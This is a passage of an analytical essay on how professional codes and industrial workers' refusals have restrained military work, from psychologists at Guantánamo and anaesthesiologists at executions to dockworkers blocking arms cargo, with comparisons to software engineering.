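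A ministry official credited the growth to efforts to promote the fund. Akahata, the Communist Party's daily newspaper, opposes the fund and largely agrees about the cause, but describes it as persistent lobbying of researchers whom the government had deprived of funding. Its *主張/軍民両用研究/研究者を欺く軍事動員やめよ* (2026) also reports that 40 national universities, about half, have now applied at least once. Both the official and the newspaper have an interest in exaggerating the ministry's influence.

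Universities may also have influenced one another, as in Granovetter's threshold model. In 2019 a university that applied was one of a handful and could expect attention. By 2026 an administrator could point to dozens of other applicants, and 11 universities won projects for the first time, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio. Applications roughly doubled or more every year from 2022 onwards, which is consistent with each year's applicants making the next year's feel safer. A steadily more persuasive ministry could produce the same pattern, so testing the theory would require evidence from inside universities about why they changed their minds.

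Some opposition remains. After Nagoya University, which has a peace charter, won a project on communications technology, protesters held a rally in the city. Junosuke Yasukawa, an emeritus professor there, told CCTV News in *日本民间团体集会 反对大学研究用于军事目的* (2026) that the charter's drafters had never confronted the university's part in the war. But refusals by the remaining objectors now make little difference to the fund, which rejected about nine in ten university applications in 2026. Even without 200 of the 291 applicants, it would have had three university proposals for every one it selected.

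Japan's defense ministry plans to make subsidies the standard form of grant to attract more universities, according to Phoenix TV's *日防卫省拟扩大民间参与军事科研* (2026). It also intends to commission weapons-development research from universities starting in fiscal 2027 or later, according to Akahata's *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026). Researchers who accept the present grants can tell colleagues that they do basic research and publish it openly, which would be harder to say of a contract to develop a weapon. The number of universities that apply for the new scheme will therefore show how much of the older norm against military research survives.

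## Professional codes and their limits: psychologists, anthropologists, doctors and chemists

The Science Council of Japan could only ask universities to review military proposals. Some professional bodies can end a member's career, so their codes ought to be better at keeping members out of work the profession condemns. This requires that breaches be detectable and that enough members agree with the rule to report colleagues who break it. The body must also control who can practise, or offenders will carry on working.

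The bodies that discipline doctors differ in how far they can restrict a doctor's work. The American Medical Association can expel a doctor, but the doctor can still treat patients. A specialty board can withdraw the certificate that most hospitals ask for. A state medical board can revoke the licence doctors legally need to practise. Only a public authority can therefore impose the heaviest penalty, which is a problem when the condemned work is the government's own.

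### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Pentagon used psychologists to help plan and observe the interrogation of detainees. Two psychologists working as CIA contractors, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, helped run a programme that most people now think included torture. According to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*, Justice Department lawyers argued in secret opinions that the CIA's methods were legal, partly because health professionals were monitoring them. Replacements without professional standing could not have supported that argument, so health professionals would have had unusual leverage if they had all refused.

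The American Psychological Association made it easier for its members to take part in detainee interrogations. In June 2005 a task force spent three days writing a report with 12 ethical guidelines, and the association's board adopted them as an emergency measure less than a week later. Psychologists could assist interrogations as long as they had no part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But the Bush administration had defined torture very narrowly and described its treatment of detainees as humane, so this condition ruled out little that the government wanted to do.

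The association later hired a Chicago lawyer, David Hoffman, whose team reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) concluded that the association's ethics director and other officials had colluded with Defense Department officials. Together they made sure that the guidelines restricted interrogators no further than the department's own rules did. The association's officials mainly wanted to curry favour with the department, which had done a lot for psychology as a profession. They also wanted good publicity and room for military psychology to grow. Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that these officials knew of the "enhanced" interrogation programme, but concluded that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately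 avoided learning more. The association had also mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national-security psychologists to protect them.

The former ethics director and four other psychologists named in the review denied wrongdoing and sued for defamation. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* recounts that a task force from the association's military division questioned the review's accuracy and completeness. If the review's main findings are right, gatekeeping power is not enough, because the people who control a code may want the work it is supposed to restrain.

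Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, took a stricter position. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association barred its members from taking part directly in interrogations. A few weeks later the Pentagon announced that it would seek advice from psychologists instead. Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations* (2006) quotes the rule and reports that Pentagon official William Winkenwerder gave the psychologists' more permissive position as one reason for the choice. An employer that loses access to one profession can recruit from a related one.

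Many psychologists objected to their association's policy. In a 2008 referendum, which Physicians for Human Rights (2008) had supported, members voted to oppose work at detention sites that violated the Constitution or international human rights standards. But the association did not clarify until 2015 that two United Nations bodies would decide which sites those were.

That clarification came with a much broader ban. The American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015) forbids psychologists to "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" national-security interrogations. At Guantánamo and similar sites, they may treat military personnel but may work with detainees only on behalf of the detainees or an independent human rights organisation. The association's council passed the resolution 157 to 1. In a letter that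 APA Division 16 (2015) reposted, the association's leaders admitted that the resolution did not amend the Ethics Code and was therefore not enforceable.

The military complied anyway. In December 2015 General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo, withdrew psychologists from work with detainees. Many states use the association's code in their licensing rules, and a spokeswoman said Kelly would not "jeopardize them losing their credentials". A state board probably could not have punished anyone for breaking the resolution, because it was not part of the code. But few psychologists would have wanted to risk a licence they needed for their whole career over a tour at Guantánamo that lasted months.

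Complying with the ban also required little change from the military. Only six psychologists served at the prison at a time, and psychiatrists, nurses and Navy corpsmen took over the mental health care of detainees. The military said that it was no longer conducting interrogations there, only interviews that detainees had asked for, so the ban didn't have to stop an interrogation that the government wanted. The ban mainly affected who treated the 107 remaining captives. This was the Pentagon's chief complaint when it asked the association to reconsider in January 2016, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016).

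In 2018, military psychologists asked the American Psychological Association to let them return to Guantánamo to provide health care. Sally Harvey, who co-wrote the proposal, said it would give detainees access to treatment if they wanted it. Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, replied that the military was itself breaking international law by keeping independent psychologists out, and that the association should not weaken its standards to accommodate this. The association's council rejected the proposal by two to one, according to The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate* (2018). Supporters had earlier circulated a memo that also sought a role in "humane interrogations", which probably did not reassure people who suspected that treatment was only the first step.

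The Pentagon's own rules still give psychologists a role in interrogations. The Department of Defense's *Behavioral Science Support (BSS) for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2019) allows them to observe interrogations, assess detainees and advise interrogators, but not to conduct or direct the questioning. They may no longer act as medical monitors or safety officers, the kind of role that had helped Justice Department lawyers defend the CIA's methods. Assignment is voluntary, and nobody may be penalized for declining it. Psychologists therefore have the right to refuse that many technology workers want, but the work continues with those who volunteer.

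The U.S. Army then stated in *Behavioral Science Support for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2023) that staff need not "adhere to the policies of any specific professional organization". The same manual uses the American Psychological Association's Ethics Code as a foundation and requires psychologists in this role to hold a licence. State boards could therefore still enforce the association's ban on assisting any national-security interrogation, but only if they adopted it. The association added a prohibition on torture to its code after the Hoffman review, but this is much narrower than the ban. A revision of the whole code was still in draft when its task force prepared to present it in August 2026, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

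The 2015 agreement has also weakened. In 2023 the council approved practice guidelines for psychologists in national security. Eidelson (2023), in *The American Psychological Association Takes Another Step—Backward*, complains that the guidelines omit the interrogation ban and that all 12 of their drafters had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA or in law-enforcement settings. Eidelson has long campaigned against such work, but the omission matters whatever one's view of that work, because a young military psychologist could read the guidelines without learning that the ban exists.

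### Doctors and executions

Lethal injection requires medical skills, such as finding a vein, giving the drugs and checking that the prisoner is unconscious. The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' involvement for decades. In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies American anaesthesiologists, adopted a policy under which it may revoke the certificate of anyone who takes part in an execution by lethal injection (*Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment*, 2014).

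The board takes no position on the death penalty. It argues that patients should never confuse the operating room with the death chamber, and a doctor who supports capital punishment can accept that argument. By contrast, the physicists' pledge against Star Wars asked signers to condemn the programme itself.

KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* cites a Washington Post report that losing certification would prevent an anaesthesiologist from working in most hospitals. About half of the 35 states that performed executions required a doctor to be present, so a profession-wide refusal could in principle have stopped executions there.

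Doctors were less united than their associations' statements suggest. Stephen Smith, president of the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists, told Missourinet (2010) that he supported the rule against taking part in executions but not the punishment for breaking it, since executions are legal. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) describes an article that similarly argues that private medical societies may expel members who take part, but that decertification goes too far. In a survey of American doctors that Neil Farber and colleagues published in 2001, 41% were willing to do at least one task that the medical association prohibits, and only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

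Doctors' refusals had already interrupted executions before the board threatened anyone. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to use its normal combination of drugs on a prisoner only if an expert made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed, then withdrew when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The state postponed the execution and has not executed anyone since, though years of litigation and a governor's moratorium also contributed. Later in 2006 another judge ordered Missouri to find an anaesthesiologist. The state wrote to 298 of them, and none agreed.

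Both refusals were powerful because a court had required a particular kind of specialist. An appeals court overturned Missouri's requirement in 2007, and the state resumed executions in 2009. Kentucky, whose procedure the US Supreme Court upheld in 2008, had a phlebotomist (someone trained to draw blood) and an emergency medical technician insert the needles. Amnesty International USA's *Medical Ethics and Executions* predicted in 2010 that the new penalty would have little effect because states could drop anaesthesiologists or change their methods. Alabama later changed its method and executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in 2024.

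States also protected doctors who were still willing to take part in executions. Missouri passed a law in 2007 that keeps the execution team's identities secret and stops licensing boards from punishing its members. That year, North Carolina's medical board announced that it might discipline doctors who took an active part in executions. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board could not do so, because state law required a doctor to attend. Because states give medical boards their power to discipline doctors, they can make an exception for executions. The anaesthesiology board is private and doesn't get its power from the state, but it can't decertify a doctor if it never learns their name.

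Secrecy and a shortage of volunteers may also have lowered the quality of the work. The surgeon who had supervised Missouri's executions testified anonymously in 2006 that he was dyslexic and sometimes confused numbers, and he had given some prisoners less anaesthetic than the state's procedure required. A hospital could probably have found someone better, but Missouri had few people to choose from.

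Drug manufacturers probably caused the states more trouble than the anaesthesiology board did. In 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic that most states used, stopped producing it, and European governments restricted exports of substitutes. States could train a technician to insert a needle much more easily than they could replace a drug supplier.

### Anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

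The US Army's Human Terrain System placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders about local people. On 31 October 2007, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) expressed disapproval of the program. The board argued that people in a war zone can't freely consent to an interview with someone attached to an armed unit, that anthropologists might be unable to disclose their profession, and that commanders might use their information to choose targets. Each problem could lead a member to break the association's code, which required informed consent and forbade harm to the people studied.

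The board also warned that the programme could endanger anthropologists who had nothing to do with it, along with the people they studied. Anthropologists depend on the trust of the people they live among, and they could lose it if those people came to associate anthropology with the US military. Every member who did fieldwork abroad therefore had a personal reason, which engineers seldom have, to keep colleagues out of the programme.

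Anthropologists broadly disliked the programme but disagreed about military work in general. A commission the association set up in 2005 neither endorsed nor opposed engagement with security agencies. The Society for Applied Anthropology, whose members use the discipline outside universities, refused to distribute a job advertisement for the programme in March 2007, although its board was almost evenly divided, according to its president (Andreatta 2007). A commentator in CNAS's *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007) thought the association's statement owed more to opposition to the Iraq War than to serious thought about academics and the military. The criticism is plausible because the statement does condemn the war, but the statement's points about consent and targeting would also apply to a popular war.

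Nobody needs a licence to call themselves an anthropologist, and the association did not adjudicate complaints under its code, so it had to rely on stigma. Stigma was probably a serious threat to a young researcher who wanted a university post, since other anthropologists would be on the hiring committee. It mattered much less to someone who had already left academia. Colleagues could easily find out who had joined the programme, but not what they did in the field. James Greer, the programme's deputy director, acknowledged that a brigade's plans were classified and that this restricted what staff could write about them.

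The Army filled most of the posts with non-anthropologists, including political scientists, sociologists, regional specialists and former soldiers. Only a few of the staff had doctorates in anthropology. The association's disapproval presumably deterred some candidates, and opponents had also organised a pledge against counterinsurgency work. But the Army would have struggled anyway to find anthropologists who knew Iraq or Afghanistan, could get a security clearance and were willing to live in a war zone. Attacks in the two countries killed three of the programme's social scientists in 2008 and early 2009. There is no record of how many qualified people declined for ethical reasons and how many because they feared being killed.

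The programme grew after the statement. Commanders had asked for a rapid expansion from 5 teams to 26, and the rush led to poor hiring and training. A later report from the association expressed serious doubts about the programme, and members of Congress and Army investigators criticised its management. The Army closed it in September 2014, when American troops were leaving Afghanistan, saying it no longer needed the teams. The anthropologists may have made the programme less effective by keeping the most suitable people away, but the Army still kept it for seven years.

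### Chemists who defended gas

A profession can also develop a norm in favour of a weapon. In 1925 the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war. The American Chemical Society campaigned against ratifying it, along with veterans' groups and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service. The Senate debated the protocol in December 1926 but set it aside without a vote, and the United States didn't ratify it until 1975.

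Professional pride had a lot to do with American chemists' opposition to a treaty that treated gas as uniquely barbaric. Well over a thousand of them had worked on gas during the First World War, and the war had shown the public that a modern country needed chemists. The treaty implied that their work on gas was shameful, but many of them thought the opposite. About 2% of American soldiers wounded by gas had died, compared with roughly a quarter of those wounded by other weapons, so chemists could argue that gas was more humane. This comparison left out the survivors' damaged lungs and eyes, and the possibility that armies would use gas in addition to shells rather than instead of them.

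Chemists also had material reasons to oppose the treaty. The American chemical industry had grown quickly when the war cut off German supplies, and it had argued for protective tariffs on the grounds that dye factories could make weapons in an emergency. The Chemical Warfare Service needed allies because other parts of the Army wanted to shrink it. It officially supported the chemists, who gave it scientific respectability, much as psychologists later did for interrogators.

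The American Chemical Society passed its resolution against the Geneva Protocol openly, and its members could see what their colleagues were doing. Most of the American public disliked gas, but stigma depends on who disapproves, and the opinions that mattered most to the chemists were those of other chemists, many of whom had served alongside them. The Senate might still have ratified the protocol if its supporters had campaigned as hard as its opponents.

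### Soviet biologists after 1972

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. From about 1973, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, including scientists who turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

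Secrecy kept the international norm against biological weapons from reaching the Soviet scientists who developed them. Foreign colleagues had no reason to shun a plague researcher they thought was making vaccines. Inside the institutes, managers divided the work so that many staff knew only their own part, and told some of them, as a cover story, that it was for defence against American weapons. Ken Alibek, a doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also secretly breaking the treaty banning biological weapons. A scientist who believes this may think that refusing the work would leave his country defenceless.

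The programme also attracted ambitious biologists because they could do advanced science and feel that they were restoring their discipline. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had suppressed genetics for a generation, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military value. Laboratories then received money, imported equipment and foreign journals that civilian scientists could seldom get.

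The Soviet state controlled scientific posts, security clearances and travel, and no independent professional society could support a researcher who objected. Researchers risked their careers if they refused the work and prison if they told foreigners about it. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. The first detailed account from inside Biopreparat reached the West only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

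The treaty probably made the programme more expensive, because the government had to build and maintain its civilian cover. But the state was willing to pay, and the cover protected the scientists from the disapproval that might have changed their minds.

### What computing lacks

Computing shares something with each of these professions, but it is closer to anthropology on the points that gave psychologists and doctors some influence.

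| Profession and work | Did members agree on a norm against it? | Could colleagues see breaches? | Could a professional body stop someone practising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists in interrogation | Mostly by 2015, with military psychologists opposed | Seldom at secret sites | Not directly, but many state licensing boards use its code |
| Anaesthesiologists in executions | Yes on the norm, less on the penalty | Not where states hid names | Largely, by withdrawing certification |
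| Anthropologists in the Human Terrain System | Mostly | They could see who joined, but not the fieldwork | No |
| American chemists and gas, 1925 | No, many favoured gas | Yes | No |
| Soviet biologists and germ weapons | No open debate | No | No, the state controlled careers |
| Software engineers and weapons | Only on some uses, such as autonomous weapons | Often not | No |

Almost anyone may write software for a living. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national licensing exam followed in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the organisers decided to discontinue it in 2019. Employers didn't ask for the licence, so engineers had no reason to get one. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had opposed licensing in 1999, partly because it thought the field knew too little about making software reliable for a licence to assure the public of anything.

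The ACM's code, last revised in 2018, tells members to avoid harm but allows for systems intended to cause it, in which case those responsible are "obligated to ensure that the harm is ethically justified". An engineer who believes in deterrence can build a missile guidance system and honestly claim to have met that standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest engineering society, asks members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An engineer could cite this clause to justify either working on air defence or refusing to.

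Both societies can expel members who break their codes, but expulsion does an engineer little harm. A vague clause without a serious penalty probably changes few decisions about weapons, since McNamara and colleagues could not detect an effect from reading the ACM code. A specific clause against autonomous weapons might do more, and most machine-learning researchers would probably have supported one in 2019. A ban on all military software would more likely have divided members, as the Human Terrain advertisement divided the applied anthropologists' board.

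In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving institutions the gatekeeping power that professional societies lack. Universities, funders, conferences and software repositories would have the authority to block the transfer or deployment of research when they found a credible risk of military use. Researchers would remain free to investigate and publish. Committees would apply preset thresholds and hear appeals, and people from the communities most exposed to military AI would share in the decisions.

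Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a simple model of why voluntary ethics fails. If n organisations share responsibility for a system and each has a probability α of coordinating with the others, the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 13% with their default values of six organisations and α = 0.95. They also model competition for military money, in which an institution gains more from accepting it when its rivals hold back. With the default values, institutions settle on a restraint level of 0.15, where 1 is the maximum.

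The model is more useful for explaining the problem than for supporting the remedy, because Sahoo and colleagues assume that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable and produces as much restraint as the rules require. North Carolina's medical board had a real veto, and a court took it away. Governments would likewise have an incentive to override a university committee that blocked a system they wanted, or to buy from a company that had no committee.

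Even a computing society with the power to revoke licences would have trouble identifying offenders. An anaesthesiologist at an execution knows what the drugs are for, but a programmer who makes image recognition faster may be helping a hospital, a car manufacturer and a drone unit at the same time. Google's work on Project Maven used TensorFlow, a free machine-learning toolkit that anyone can download, and it would be unreasonable to discipline everyone who had fixed a bug in it. Developers of a general-purpose language model may likewise be unable to see what a customer on a classified network asks it to do.

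A code could avoid this difficulty by regulating what engineers find out instead of what their software eventually does. It might require members to ask who the customer is and what the system is for, and to decline the work if the employer won't answer. An engineer would know whether she had complied, and colleagues could check. Aiken and colleagues found that few AI professionals always know who is funding their projects, so employers would find such a rule very inconvenient.

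## Strikes and refusals by industrial workers

In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, refused to work on a Chilean air force engine, although no professional code required him to refuse. The factory overhauled jet engines for airlines and air forces. According to The Herald, Fulton picked up the card for his next job and saw whose engine it was. Six months earlier, the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets had bombed the presidential palace during General Augusto Pinochet's coup.

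Industrial workers like Fulton have no professional body to bar others from doing the work. But sometimes the goods can't reach the customer unless these workers handle them, which can give them more control than any professional code could.

### Chile's engines at East Kilbride

A few days after the coup in Chile, the shop stewards at Fulton's factory, whom union members elect to represent them, passed a motion condemning the new regime. A Communist named Robert Somerville proposed it, and a steward on the right of the union seconded it. So Fulton could expect support when he later refused the engine, and the whole factory soon endorsed his decision. According to Jacobin's *Workers Can Halt the War Machine* (2024), 3,000 union members took part in the boycott. They refused to work on four Chilean engines or to let them leave.

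Chile couldn't easily send its engines elsewhere because East Kilbride was by then the only plant in the world that serviced them, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018). The workers also held the four engines, so the boycott kept Chile from getting them back as well as from having them repaired.

Chile's engines became a political embarrassment. Hansard (1978), the record of British parliamentary debates, records members of the House of Lords complaining in June 1978 that the engines had been in Scotland for over four years. A Scottish court had ruled in Chile's favour, but the engines needed an export licence, which the Labour government was still considering. A minister said the government was using its influence with the unions. One peer asked whether foreigners would keep buying British engines if they couldn't be sure of getting them reconditioned. The boycott thus threatened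 British engine exports, a much larger business than the repair of four engines.

The boycott ended later that year. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, blames pressure from management, the government and union officials. It adds that the workers left the engines' bolts loose and stored the engines outdoors without protection from corrosion. Lorries took the engines away at night in August 1978, and Chile got them back. Rolls-Royce doesn't seem to have dismissed anyone for taking part. In 2015 Chile gave Fulton, Somerville and their colleague John Keenan its highest honour for foreign civilians.

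The military effect is harder to establish. Bustos Sierra (2015) states its claim in its title, *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years*. But a Hunter has one engine, so holding four engines could directly ground only four of the several dozen aircraft Chile had bought. For the boycott to have grounded half the air force, other engines must have worn out in Chile because nobody would overhaul them. Britain had also embargoed military spares, and History of War's *Hawker Hunter Mark 71* attributes the decline in serviceable Hunters to that embargo. Both causes would have grounded aircraft in the same way, so the number grounded doesn't show how much the boycott contributed.

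Chile found other ways to keep an air force. The United States delivered new F-5 fighters in 1976. After Chile helped Britain in the Falklands War of 1982, Britain gave it twelve old Hunters to strip for parts, and Chile flew Hunters until 1995. The boycott probably weakened the air force for a few years, but no one has shown that the physicists' pledge against Star Wars had even that much effect.

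### Polaroid and the South African passbooks

In 1970, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, two Black employees of Polaroid in Massachusetts, discovered that South Africa was using the company's products to make passbooks. The apartheid government forced Black South Africans to carry these internal passports, which controlled where they could live and work. Polaroid's ID-2 system photographed a person and issued a plastic identity card in 30 seconds, according to Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers*.

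Hunter and Williams formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that the company leave South Africa, condemn apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements. But the group was small and wasn't a union, and its members' jobs gave them no control over sales in South Africa. A distributor there, Frank & Hirsch, already had the cameras and film. So the group relied on leaflets, rallies and a call for consumers to boycott Polaroid. The company was vulnerable to this pressure because it sold to the public and had a liberal reputation, which Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* acknowledged even while criticizing the company.

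Polaroid partly conceded, banning sales to the South African government and sending a group of employees to investigate. In January 1971 it announced that it would continue its other sales there while its distributor improved the pay and training of Black staff. Williams had already left by the next month, when Polaroid fired Hunter, who had continued to support the boycott.

The ban on government sales mattered more than it first seemed. In 1977 a former employee of Frank & Hirsch produced evidence that the distributor had secretly kept supplying the government. The Boston Globe published the story in November, and Polaroid ended its business with the distributor. The workers' campaign had led to the promise that the distributor broke, but in seven years the campaign alone had not moved Polaroid to leave. The company might have stayed much longer without the leaked documents.

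Leaving also cost Polaroid little, because South Africa provided well under 1% of its sales. Even so, the company did not give in until years after Hunter lost her job. The government kept enforcing the pass laws until 1986, so it evidently found other ways to photograph people. The workers changed their employer's contracts, mostly through stigma, but did not noticeably reduce what the state could do.

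### Dockworkers and arms cargo

Dockworkers have more control over military goods than Polaroid's staff had. In April 2008 the Chinese ship An Yue Jiang reached Durban with 77 tonnes of arms for Zimbabwe, whose government was attacking its opponents after a disputed election. The cargo reportedly included 3 million rounds of rifle ammunition and 1,500 rocket-propelled grenades (Human Rights Watch, 2008). Zimbabwe has no coast, so the arms had to cross a neighbouring country.

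The South African government had approved the transit, but dockers in the transport union SATAWU refused to unload the ship. On 18 April, eight days after it arrived, the High Court barred the arms from crossing the country, and the ship left. A church leader had obtained the court order, which SATAWU (2008) called an important complement to the workers' stance. The order also made the dockers' position safer, because they were now refusing to move goods that nobody could lawfully send on.

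According to IndustriALL (2009), a global union federation, the ship spent five weeks looking for another port. CUPE's *South African dock workers stop 'ship of shame'* cites reports that Angolan dockers also refused the cargo and that China recalled it. But two Durban shop stewards quoted in South African Labour Bulletin's *What happens in Zimbabwe affects us* (2021) thought the arms might have reached Zimbabwe through Angola. Even if the arms never arrived, Zimbabwe's government had enough weapons to terrorise the opposition, whose candidate withdrew before the second round of voting in June.

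Shippers can get around dockers who refuse a cargo by trying the next port, much as employers can replace workers who refuse a job, and European unions have tried to prevent this by coordinating. In June 2025 dockers at Fos-sur-Mer, near Marseille, set aside 19 pallets of metal links for machine-gun ammunition bound for Israel. Their union had arranged for dockers in Genoa, the ship's next stop, to look for the pallets if the French didn't find them in time. The Fos dockers loaded everything else, and the links apparently went back to the manufacturer, according to Shomrim's *In Europe, longshoremen organize to keep weapons parts from shipping to Israel*. The socialist news site WSWS (2025) reports that Greek dockers intercepted military-grade steel at Piraeus the next month. The shipper rerouted it to Genoa, where the dockers' union also refused it and threatened to strike, and the containers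 went back to the Far East.

A union leader at Fos told AFP that in France nobody else may load a cargo that dockers have refused. A few dozen dockers can therefore stop a shipment if they can identify it. Those at Fos found the ammunition links because Disclose's *France to deliver equipment for machine guns in Israel* had given the ship's name, the date and the number of pallets. According to ZNetwork's report on the same investigation, similar shipments had left the port on 3 April and 22 May without being stopped.

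Identifying the goods is even harder at Gioia Tauro in southern Italy, where containers move from one ship to another without formally entering the country. The port handled the equivalent of 4.5 million standard containers in 2025, more than 12,000 a day. "A simple worker can't know the contents," a union leader says in Progressive International's *Instruments of Death* (2026). Campaigners abroad told the unions about steel travelling from India to Israel, which the unions believe was for ammunition. The dockers checked what they could, and the unions filed complaints and picketed, but customs officials had the power to hold the steel. In late October 2026, 17 containers were still at the port while Italy's arms-export authority decided whether they could continue.

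Sometimes a blockade stops only a small part of a cargo. In August 2025, about 40 Genoa dockers boarded a Saudi ship and blocked the loading of a cannon, but found the ship was already carrying tanks, ammunition and explosives from earlier stops. Later that year, dockers in Livorno refused for two days to handle an Israeli-owned container ship, which then left. Giuffrida (2025), in *‘Starting to be very afraid’*, calls the protest a triumph but notes that the ship was bound for the United States and Canada. The dockers put pressure on its owner but may not have kept anything from the Israeli army.

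Most dockers who take part in these refusals seem to keep their jobs, perhaps because dismissing a whole shift is hard, but employers have dismissed some of their leaders. Domenico Macrì, who organises dockers at Gioia Tauro, lost his job there in 2023, after about 20 years and before the dispute over the steel. He calls the dismissal political and is challenging it in court. In Sweden, an employer dismissed Erik Helgeson, a leader of the dockworkers' union, after its members voted to blockade military trade with Israel. The union sued and campaigned for his reinstatement, according to Labor Notes' *European Dockworkers Refuse to Load Weapons Aimed at Palestine*.

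The dockers' biggest joint action came on 30 October 2026, when more than 25 unions called strikes and protests at 113 ports in 22 countries. MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Against Arms Shipments at More Than 100 Ports Globally* (2026) reports that organisers had predicted it could disrupt over 40% of Mediterranean cargo. But some unions planned only short walkouts or demonstrations, and the Italian government ordered transport workers back to work. The logistics experts consulted for Corbet's *Dockworkers worldwide strike against arms shipments and to demand better working conditions* (2026) expected one day to make little difference to world trade. A ship carrying shells can easily wait a day, so a short general stoppage probably does less to keep weapons from an army than a targeted refusal of 19 pallets.

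The strikers also asked for higher pay and for doctors on ships that cross war zones, as Anagnostopoulou (2026) reports in *Dockworkers strike in Europe and beyond against arms shipments, war deaths*. The unions' joint call opposed automation as well. Such demands attract members who care little about arms exports, and may make a strike less vulnerable to legal challenge. They also make it harder to tell what the strike achieved, since an employer could settle by raising pay and continue handling weapons.

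Even completely successful refusals in Italy would barely reduce Israel's supply of weapons. *European dockworkers demand halt to arms shipments to Israel* (Pinna, 2025) reports that the United States provides almost 70% of Israel's arms imports and Italy less than 1%. These figures leave out arms that other countries send through Italian ports, and a shortage of one small part can delay a whole weapon. Still, Israel gets most of its imported arms from a friendly superpower, so it is much less exposed to refusals than Chile was when only one factory could service its engines.

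### Workers whose jobs depend on weapons

The longest recent strike at an American weapons manufacturer was over pay, not conscience. On 4 August 2025, about 3,200 machinists who build F-15 and F-18 fighters at Boeing's plants around St Louis walked out. They stayed out for 101 days, which hampered production, and Boeing began hiring permanent replacements. After rejecting four offers, they accepted a contract that raised average wages by 24% and paid a $6,000 bonus, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike* (2025). Their union's leaders said the machinists were ready to get back to building "the world's most advanced military aircraft", as Catchpole and Tiwary report.

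The machinists had the power to interrupt the supply of weapons, and they used it to get a larger share of weapons revenue. If they had persuaded the Pentagon to buy fewer fighters, many of them would have lost their jobs. This is a serious objection to relying on unions to restrain military work. A union follows its median member, and at a weapons plant that member needs the next order to pay the mortgage. Unions at such plants therefore often lobby for military contracts.

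The workers who successfully refused military goods had much less at stake. Four engines were a tiny part of the work at East Kilbride, and the ammunition links at Fos weighed 14 tonnes, in a port that handles over 70 million tonnes of goods a year. Nobody's job depended on the engines or the links. Unions are probably most willing to refuse military work where it is a sideline, and least willing at the specialised contractors that do most of it.

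The shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace tried to remove the conflict between jobs and conscience. Lucas made aircraft components in Britain, about half of them for military customers, and its managers planned to lay off at least a fifth of the workforce. The stewards' joint committee represented 13,000 manual and office workers at 17 sites. As well as opposing the cuts, the stewards asked their colleagues what else they could make with their existing skills and machines. In January 1976 they published a plan with about 150 proposals, including kidney machines, heat pumps, a hybrid engine and a vehicle that could run on both road and rail. They wanted first to save jobs and second to make things that society needed.

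Management rejected the plan, saying the company's existing products were the best guarantee of employment. Almost exactly two years later, the company announced closures, according to a press release from the unions that an MP quoted in a 1979 debate recorded in Hansard. A history of the dispute published by the IWW, a radical union, stresses that military work was unusually profitable. Management was also defending its right to decide what the company made. It preferred to deal with the official unions separately and would not bargain over the plan with the stewards' unofficial committee.

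The managers may have been right on commercial grounds. A company that is good at making small numbers of very precise, expensive parts could easily lose money on heat pumps, which have to be cheap, and it could have sold kidney machines only if the health service had the budget to buy them. But the government was already the customer for much of Lucas's military work, so it could have placed civilian orders instead. It did not, and MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan* concludes that the Labour government and the unions were unable to put enough pressure on management. The company dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leading designers, in 1981.

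The Lucas workers could have stopped production by themselves, but they needed the company's capital and a willing customer to make something else. A conversion plan therefore requires more power than a refusal does. Such a plan can still help a union persuade members that opposing weapons contracts doesn't have to mean unemployment, if they believe somebody will carry it out. After Lucas, members have reason to want a funded commitment before they give up any military work.

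### Whether software workers have the same power

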